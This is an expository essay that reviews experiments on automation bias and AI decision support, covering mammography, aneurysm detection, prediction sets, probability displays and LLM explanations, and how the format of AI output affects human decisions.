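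An effect at a cut-off doesn't imply a large effect overall. For Virginia's nonviolent offenders, the tool moved jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high scores and left the total unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analyses an experiment with a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, reports that providing the assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions on average. Harsher decisions for some defendants could likewise have offset more lenient ones for others, or the assessment could mostly have agreed with what the judge would have done without it.

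Doctors worry about lawsuits rather than elections. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 mock jurors to consider a radiologist accused of missing an abnormality. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had detected the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too, so the B in the doctor's formula is probably greater than zero. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates tended to make them more forgiving. A juror who knows that many of the program's positive labels are false can see why a careful radiologist might reject one.

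### An instruction or a description

The wording of advice can matter even when the advice comes from a biased system and nobody faces a lawsuit. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran a web experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise responded to mental health emergencies by calling for either medical help or the police. Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a biased or an unbiased system, worded either as a recommendation to act or as a flag that described the case.

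Without advice, participants' decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the biased advice came as a descriptive flag instead.

Participants probably weren't acting out of fear of punishment, since the emergencies were imaginary and nobody would sue them or vote them out. Perhaps they assumed that the system named an action only when its analysis of the evidence strongly supported one, whereas a flag left them to assess the evidence themselves. Instructions may therefore influence people even when there is no threat of blame, with blame adding to that influence in a courtroom or a hospital.

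It was good that participants resisted the flags, because the advice was biased, but the same resistance would be a disadvantage if a flag correctly identified something they had missed. Designers also can't assume that a description is always harmless. In Kentucky, the labels "low" and "moderate" described defendants without telling judges what to do, yet there was already a gap of 7.9 points between them before the legislature recommended anything.

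## Radiologists who are given an AI's label

Some programs that read medical images suggest a BI-RADS category, from the standard scale for breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean a normal or benign result, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer and often lead to a biopsy. Other programs flag the whole exam or mark suspicious spots on the image. A program that only marks spots displays nothing for many exams. The program in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives each exam a score and each mark its own score.

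Experimenters have tested how radiologists respond to these outputs, usually by making some of them wrong.

### A wrong category on the screen

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. A simulated AI suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were correct for all 10 mammograms in a practice set, but wrong for 12 of the 40 in the test set. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

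| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but little when it was correct. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, yet even they chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

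The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made alone. Requiring the exact category is also a strict test, because choosing 2 instead of 1 counts as an error even though both categories mean the woman doesn't need further checks.

The practice set gave the radiologists good reason to trust the AI. Someone who starts out treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, and then sees ten correct suggestions out of ten, should put the chance that the next one is correct at 11/12, or about 92%. In the test set, only 70% were correct. A radiologist who expected to be right less than 92% of the time on their own could reasonably have deferred to the program at first.

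A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan used smaller errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of a working AI's suggestions by one category. When radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they saw it after deciding, they changed a correct answer to match it in 34% of cases.

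The similar rates are some evidence against the common advice, repeated in the article, that radiologists should read the image before they look at the AI's output. Both rates roughly halved when a heatmap showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, but the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, when the readers had had more practice.

### When the software marks nothing

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marks only those that score 10 or more. The researchers deliberately chose many exams that the software had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had failed to mark and 14 normal exams on which it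 had marked something.

For the cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But for the normal exams that the software wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21% to 39% with AI.

One exam offers a possible explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the exam without the AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps a score of 35% seemed low enough to be reassuring. The readers may also have been reassured because the software had not marked some other spot that had worried them.

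The readers always used the AI in the second round, which complicates the comparison. If they had become less willing to recall women by then, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity would have risen, whatever the AI displayed. Eye-tracking gives some evidence against this, since Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' visual search changed only on exams where the AI was wrong.

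The changes in gaze were small, however. On the cancers the software failed to mark, the readers' eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

Readers who are used to seeing marks on suspicious spots may take an image without marks to be "normal", even though the display doesn't include that word. The software computes scores but hides those below 10, so a region that scores 9 looks the same as one that scores 0. Taib and colleagues' results fit this interpretation without proving it, because decisions and eye movements don't show what the readers took a missing mark to mean. Some of the 14 cancers may also have been on images with marks in the wrong place.

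An older experiment separated those two situations. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers saw 60 exams with marks from a program called R2 ImageChecker, and another 19 saw the same exams without the marks. The table shows how often each group correctly decided whether to recall the woman.

| Exam | Readers with the marks | Readers without the marks |
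|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks at all | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, no marks at all | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference, 25 percentage points, was for cancers on images with no marks at all. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Without them, the readers with the software recalled 33% of the cancers on unmarked images, compared with 54% for the other readers. The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so part of the gap could be due to differences between the readers themselves.

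Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the readers took an unmarked image as strong evidence that the exam was normal. R2 ImageChecker placed about two marks on the average exam, and most were false alarms, so the absence of marks could be more informative than their presence. Readers may then have stopped searching too soon, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. In the second case, they were using the program to classify findings, although its designers had meant it only to draw attention to them.

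These readers also had reason to trust an unmarked image. All 20 had used the program in an earlier trial, where the unmarked images in each set of 60 exams included one or two cancers and 6 to 11 normal exams. Between 8% and 25% of unmarked images were therefore cancers. In the new set, 9 of 27 (33%) were, and the researchers didn't warn the readers of the change. Similarly, a "positive" test result is less likely to mean disease in a population where the disease is rarer.

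Taib and colleagues' experiment differed much more from ordinary practice. The exams that the software treated as negative included 14 cancers and only 6 normal exams. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has a cancer, nearly every exam that the software leaves unmarked is normal. A reader who had learned to trust unmarked images in a screening clinic would therefore have done badly in the experiment. The fall from 71% to 39% shows what can happen when the software misses a cancer, but it doesn't measure how often patients come to harm.

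### False alarms and inexperienced readers

The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study coped well with false alarms, but beginners seem to find them harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm.

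Without AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 readings of these false findings. With AI, they were certain in only 7, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these findings rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

The software also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Most readers thought missing an aneurysm was worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so some of them might accept this trade-off.

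Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. That risk is the extra blame that lowered the doctor's cut-off in the earlier formula, and the mock jurors' verdicts suggest that the worry is reasonable. Some of the additional scans may therefore have come from fear of lawsuits rather than belief in the AI.

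Two studies from 2026 tested residents, who are doctors training as radiologists. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents assigned a BI-RADS category to each of 223 breasts. Four weeks later they saw their own answers again, together with the unaltered output of a commercial program that labels each breast "no findings" or rates suspicion as low, medium or high.

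The residents changed their category in 9.7% of readings, usually toward the label. When the label was "no findings", they lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. When it was "high suspicion", they raised the category 63 times and lowered it 3 times. Of the 216 changes, 131 moved closer to the category that two experts had chosen and 80 moved further away.

The label affected the residents' confidence more than their answers. In 325 readings, they kept the same category but changed how sure they were of it, and in 271 of these they said they had trusted the AI over their own first judgement. By subtraction, the AI had reported "no findings" in 200 of the 325. Confidence mostly rose across the study, but no group reread the images without the AI, so some of the rise may have come from seeing them a second time.

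The other study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), gave residents a number as well as words. It used 15 imaginary cases written with the help of ChatGPT. Twenty residents read written descriptions of each patient and the images, but did not see any images. Each case came with a percentage labelled as the AI's estimate of the risk of cancer, followed by an explicit "AI interpretation". The residents saw either a version that agreed with the experts or one in which the interpretation was wrong and the estimate was off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

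Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For patients with cancer, the figures were 92% and 48%. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did about equally well either way (90.7% and 89.3%). Wrong advice could also affect the decision without affecting the diagnosis. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents still chose the correct BI-RADS group, their recommendation matched the AI's error in 19.4% of cases.

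So showing a percentage doesn't prevent overreliance. But we can't tell from the study whether the residents followed the number or the interpretation, because they always saw both and the two always agreed. The number and the interpretation might have led to different decisions if residents had seen them separately. The study counted any risk up to 32% as low. A doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should order a biopsy at any risk above 10%. That doctor would have reason to order one for a patient at 30% risk, but might decide to wait if shown only "low risk".

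### Wrong labels and wrong estimates

Most of these experiments varied whether the AI was right, but not whether the radiologist saw a label or an estimate. A radiologist who follows a wrong "BI-RADS 2" might also have followed a wrong "1% chance of cancer", in which case the problem would be the prediction rather than how the software reported it. The experiments therefore measure reliance on AI, not the effect of replacing a score with a label.

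Researchers could use Taib and colleagues' set-up to test directly whether hiding low scores contributes to the fall in sensitivity. They would show one group of readers the usual display and another group every score, including those below 10. If readers who saw a score of 8 on a cancer recalled the woman more often than readers who saw no mark, hiding the scores would account for part of the fall. According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output to reduce automation bias, but the mammogram experiment included no such comparison.

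### Screening exams that no radiologist reads

If a program clears exams without a radiologist, automation bias can't affect those exams, and the result depends entirely on the program and its cut-off. A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 tested this in a screening programme in Córdoba, Spain. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a version of Transpara scored the exams of 31,301 women from 1 to 10. It labelled exams scoring 1 to 7 as low risk, and these counted as normal without a human reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

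Every exam also went through the programme's standard process, in which two radiologists read it without AI. The researchers could therefore compare both methods on the same women and see which cancers the "low risk" label would have missed.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI clears "low risk" exams |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
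| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI method found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings, but it recalled more women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the recall rate as noninferior, meaning not worse than the standard rate by more than an agreed margin, but the rate rose by 14.8%, which exceeds the 5% margin. The totals imply roughly 190 more false alarms for 30 more cancers, or about six per cancer. By the earlier cut-off formula, that is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary recall. This assumes every additional cancer was worth finding, although some were at a very early stage and might never have caused harm.

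The "low risk" label can't have caused the rise in detection, because clearing an exam without reading it can only miss cancers. The rise must have come from the exams that radiologists did read, where they had the AI's help and far fewer normal images to get through. Clearing the 19,917 "low risk" exams saved 39,834 readings but missed 11 cancers that the standard process found, or about one cancer per 1,800 exams and one per 3,600 readings saved.

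A screening programme can use these figures to judge whether the cut-off suits its priorities. The label was weaker on exams that used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a three-dimensional image. These exams accounted for nine of the 11 missed cancers, although fewer than half of the women had one.

A different cut-off would change how many exams are cleared and how many cancers are missed. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculates the effect of two cut-offs in a Norwegian programme that also used scores from 1 to 10. Clearing scores of 1 to 5 would have covered 55.4% of 99,489 exams and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found. Clearing scores up to 7 would have covered 70.8% and missed 21 cancers, which is about 15,300 more exams cleared and six more cancers missed.

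Neither set of figures includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Finding those requires following the women until some of them develop symptoms. The Spanish trial couldn't compare the two methods this way because every woman had both. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one or two radiologists read each exam, depending on the AI's assessment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the group without AI. This is reassuring about giving low-risk exams less attention, but at least one radiologist still read each of them.

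Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany, where radiologists still read exams that software had tagged "normal". For exams where at least one radiologist used the software, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher than for other exams, and the recall rate was about the same. Some of the authors worked for the software's supplier.

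In this group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose exams were tagged "normal" and found 20 cancers among them, or about one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the tagged exams, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. They suggest that the tag may help through automation bias, because radiologists are less likely to recall a healthy woman when the software has tagged her exam as normal.

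The tag may also have made them miss some cancers. The software also assessed the exams in the other group, but the radiologists who read them did not use its display. They found 25 cancers in 107,164 exams that the software classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The radiologists in the AI group found 20 in 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. These are small numbers, and the radiologists chose which exams to read with the software, so the difference may have another cause. They also recalled slightly more of the "normal" exams in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), and they would probably have recalled fewer if the tag had simply reassured them. Any loss was small next to the 204 cancers they found after a separate alert prompted them to recheck an exam they had judged normal.

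European rules may keep radiologists involved for now. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, treats replacing one of the two readers as the most that current guidelines and the AI Act allow, but adds that the Act's human oversight requirement still needs a precise definition. Radiologists may look only briefly at exams that AI has already labeled. In the German study, they spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on untagged exams, although the tagged exams were probably also easier to read.

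## Labels tested against probabilities and other formats

Most of the mammogram experiments varied whether the AI's answer was right. To measure how a label affects a decision, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only how they present it.

According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, Tschandl and colleagues used three formats in their 2020 study: a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, and pictures of similar spots. The two numerical formats give a doctor different information, so a designer who decides to show a number still has to choose which one. A "20% chance of malignancy" could mean a 20% chance of melanoma, which can spread quickly, or an 18% chance of a slow-growing cancer and a 2% chance of melanoma, in which case the patient can probably wait longer for an appointment.

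### A bare answer or an answer with probabilities

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 100 university students to five groups of 20. Each student solved ten visual puzzles, in which one panel is missing from a grid of shapes. One group worked without AI, and another saw only an AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for every option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles.

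Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with the AI solved 53.5% to 60.5%, depending on the format. The group that saw probabilities did best, but the four AI groups didn't differ significantly. Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. Each group had 80 chances to recover (20 students with four wrong answers each). Students recovered 30 times (37.5%) with probabilities and 13 times (16.2%) with written explanations. The differences in recovery across the four formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

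The probabilities came from a network trained on such puzzles, while the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model. The two groups therefore saw answers from different models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with logic questions from the American law school admission test, because ChatGPT-5 supplied all the answers and probabilities. ChatGPT-5 also wrote one set of explanations, and experts wrote another. The researchers assigned 80 students to four groups of 20. The AI was again wrong on four of ten questions.

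| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw probabilities corrected a few more errors than those who saw only the answer, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers, so the two groups scored about the same. A student who accepted every answer would have scored 60%. Only the group that read the AI's own explanations scored higher than that.

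The probabilities did little to help students spot wrong answers, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned those answers a very high probability. If a model gives 98% to both its correct answers and its mistakes, nobody can use the number to tell them apart. The choice of questions probably made this worse, because Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and included four that the model got wrong. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on such a selection.

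Explanations don't always help either. In a smaller experiment with the visual puzzles, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation. A written argument may be easier to check against a verbal question than against a grid of shapes, but the two tasks also used different models, so the experiments can't isolate the reason.

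### One word or a graph on an X-ray

*Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format* (2025) has the most direct comparison of a word with a number. Five experienced radiologists and three residents read chest X-rays for signs of COVID. They saw the AI's output as one word ("normal", "mild", "moderate" or "severe"), a probability graph, a heatmap, or a heatmap with a graph.

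The format of the AI's output hardly affected whether readers thought a patient had COVID. Fewer than 1% of their decisions changed from right to wrong after they saw the output, and about 1% changed from wrong to right. Most of their decisions were already correct without the AI, so no format could help much, and a study with eight readers could easily miss a small effect. The more complex displays tended to take longer to read. Eye-tracking showed readers looking back and forth more often between the X-ray and the AI's output.

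Format mattered more in a study closer to the case of the woman with the cough. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) asked ten radiologists to look for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, without AI and with three AI displays. Of the X-rays, 81 had a nodule or mass. The scores below are the chance that a reader rates a random X-ray with a nodule or mass as more suspicious than a random normal one.

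| Display | Score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 |
| Text | 0.87 |
| Text and a confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, a confidence score and marks on the image | 0.80 |

Only the text display differed significantly from no AI. The result with a confidence score is as far below 0.82 as the text result is above it, but was far from significant (p = 0.46), so the score probably affected the ten readers very unevenly. These results don't establish that the score harmed the readers, but it clearly didn't help, and any benefit from the text disappeared when the score was shown beside it.

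Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display that showed everything, even though it scored lower (0.80) than another display (0.87).

### How people distort a stated probability

A doctor who reads "30%" may not act as if the chance were 30%. In prospect theory, a model of decision-making by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The usual formula for the weight that someone gives to a stated probability p is

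w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is between 0 and 1, and at 1 there is no distortion. An international survey estimated γ at 0.71 for Americans, which produces these weights:

| Stated probability | 2% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the decision | 6% | 17% | 33% | 60% | 79% |

The distortion is small at 30% but matters near 10%, the best cut-off for a doctor who considers a missed nodule nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. That doctor should send home a patient with a 6% chance of a nodule, but may order the scan because a 6% chance is weighted as if it were about 12%.

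In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to cancel out this distortion by adjusting the displayed probability. To make someone act as if the chance were 80%, the program should display about 91%, according to the formula. They tested this in two experiments with American online workers. In one, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment.

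Different groups saw the model's original probabilities, calibrated ones, or either set with the correction for distortion. Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed the predictions, but actions followed them significantly more closely when the probabilities were both calibrated and corrected. People's stated trust in the system was about the same for all four versions.

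However, the errors that calibration could correct were small. The original probabilities were off by an average of about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, and someone rating themselves "somewhat likely" or "very likely" to cancel a picnic might not change their answer over a difference of that size. A model with much larger errors would be a better test.

The measure is also a correlation between predictions and actions, so it shows that people followed the system more closely, not that they decided better. The correction also makes the displayed probability inaccurate, because the event happens only 80% of the time when the program displays 91%. This would mislead a reader who doesn't distort probabilities and cause errors in another program that used the 91% in a calculation.

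Nizri and colleagues cite earlier studies that raise the same difficulty. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that people could make more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that showing people a model's actual confidence scores helped them judge when to trust it but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it.

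### Reasons and lists of alternatives

A program can show its reasons for choosing a label, or other possible answers, instead of a number. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, making 2,020 assessments in all. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a menu.

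One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

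When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was otherwise correct. With the other two formats, they followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. This seems odd, since doctors learn to consider alternatives to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the lists and the step-by-step reasoning were both around 200 words long.

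The quality of the advice also varied with the format. GPT-4's diagnosis was correct in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and 13 when it wrote a list, counting only the first item. The figures for wrong advice are therefore based on four to seven cases per format, and the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more plausible than the others. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but the advantage was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Some of the 12.2 points probably came from better answers, but the experiment can't show exactly how many.

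A program can also show the evidence it used without writing an argument. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied programs that first detect features people can recognise, then work out the label from those features alone. Such a program might detect time pressure and a request to open an attachment before labelling an email "fraudulent". Some people saw only the label, and others also saw the detected features. Another group could change the features and watch the label update.

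Among 363 people sorting emails, accuracy was 81% with the label alone and 83% with the features, which isn't a significant difference. The features did help with emails that the program got wrong. People classified 68% of those correctly with the features and 55% with only the label. A reader who sees no deadline in an email can tell that the program has wrongly detected time pressure, but can't check the bare word "fraudulent" in this way.

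Bogani and colleagues also asked 342 people to distinguish two species of sparrow. Accuracy was again similar with and without the features. Only people who changed a feature at least once were more accurate than those given the label alone (86% against 79%), and the people who made changes may have been more careful to begin with. About a third of the people who could change the features never did.

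### Prediction sets

Spitzer's lists always had five items. A prediction set is a list whose length depends on how uncertain the model is. It contains every class the model can't rule out at a preset error rate.

Suppose a later scan confirms that the woman with the cough has a nodule, and a second program estimates what it is. The program assigns a 55% probability to an old scar, 25% to an infection, 15% to cancer and 5% to something else. To build a prediction set with a 10% error rate, the supplier collects the records of 99 earlier patients whose diagnoses are known. For each patient, it calculates 1 minus the probability the program assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a higher value means a worse prediction.

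The supplier then sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th lowest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that value is 0.80, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%, so the doctor sees "scar or infection". With a 5% error rate, the supplier takes the 95th lowest value. If that is 0.88, the minimum drops to 12% and the doctor sees "scar, infection or cancer".

The method works even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains her true diagnosis. The guarantee can fail if the population or the equipment changes, as when a software upgrade shifted the breast screening programme's scores.

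A set of possible labels can show uncertainty that a single label does not. If the first program had used the 20% limit, its 0.30 would have produced the set "nodule or no nodule" instead of "negative". *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a prototype for lung cancer treatment and interprets a set with both answers as a sign that the measurements are inconclusive. A patient with such a result needs closer monitoring or more tests rather than a change of treatment. The prototype displays the probabilities beside the set.

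For a yes-or-no question, though, a prediction set amounts to three labels. Under the same 20% limit, a score below 0.20 becomes "no nodule", a score above 0.80 becomes "nodule", and anything between becomes "either". These cut-offs come from the error rate and don't reflect how bad each mistake would be. In the example with four diagnoses, the set with a 10% error rate leaves out cancer, which has a 15% chance, because the method treats leaving out a cancer as no worse than leaving out a scar.

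The guarantee is also easy to misread. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), a specialist text on the method, says that when a set at the 95% level contains two diseases, the patient has one of them with 95% probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn against this reading, because the guarantee is an average over many patients. Suppose a program's sets contain the true diagnosis for all of 800 easy patients but only half of 200 difficult ones. The sets are right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, which meets a 90% guarantee, but that figure overstates how reliable a set is for a difficult patient.

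Hullman and colleagues' main criticism is that a prediction set doesn't rank its members by credibility, so the best way to use it is unclear. They cite a result that sets are ideal for someone who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. A doctor with that aim would investigate cancer whenever it was in the set, whether its probability was 15% or 85%. Most doctors don't work that way and wouldn't have the resources to.

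Prediction sets can include too many classes as well as too few. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the classes several experts assigned to the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

### Sets in the hands of users

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 450 people identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. They worked without the model's help, with a list of its three most likely answers, or with a prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

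People did significantly better with prediction sets than with lists of three on all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The benefit was largest when the set had only one member, meaning the model was confident enough to give a single label instead of alternatives. The model's top answer was correct for 67.2% of the comments, so people would have done better by copying it. Nobody in the trial saw probabilities, so it can't show whether sets work better than probabilities.

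Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to choose labels for images from 1,000 possibilities. One group had no AI help, one saw the model's top label with its score, one saw the top ten labels with their scores, and one saw a prediction set without scores. Three-quarters of the images had heavy blur, frost or snow added to make the model less reliable. The table shows people's estimated accuracy for four types of image.

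| Images | Top label with score | Ten labels with scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hard, about 8 labels in the set | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, about 30 labels in the set | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, about 91 labels in the set | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, where the model was reliable, a single label with a score worked best and a longer list hindered people. On hard altered images, the top label was almost always wrong. People without AI got 23.6% of the images in the third row right, compared with 16.9% for those who saw a wrong label with a score. In the last row, people without AI scored 52.2%, slightly more than those who searched through 91 labels. Long lists also lowered accuracy on hard normal images, from 74.2% with about 8 labels to 52.8% with about 51.

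The displays differed in length as well as in whether they showed scores, so comparing scores with sets can't separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues also asked people how much they would pay to use the same display again. The answers were nearly identical, between $1.70 and $1.84. People offered slightly less for the sets than for the ten labels, even though the sets had earned them the largest bonus on average.

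*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which prediction sets improved people's accuracy less on groups that the model classified poorly, such as older people. The disparity grew when the sets were made to contain the right answer equally often for every group, and in some cases people did worse with the sets than with no help. A model that is bad at classifying older people has to put more labels in their sets to reach the same guarantee, and people use long sets badly.

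### What people left unused

None of these experiments found a clear gain from adding a probability to a label, so adding one doesn't reliably fix the problems that labels cause. These results are consistent with Blackwell's theorem because it assumes that people use the score correctly, and many of the participants evidently didn't.

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probabilities scored 60.5%. The researchers later applied a simple rule to those students' answers. If the AI's highest probability was well above its second highest, they replaced the student's answer with the AI's, and otherwise they kept the student's answer. The rule scored 69.5%, which suggests roughly how much the students could have gained by using the probabilities better.

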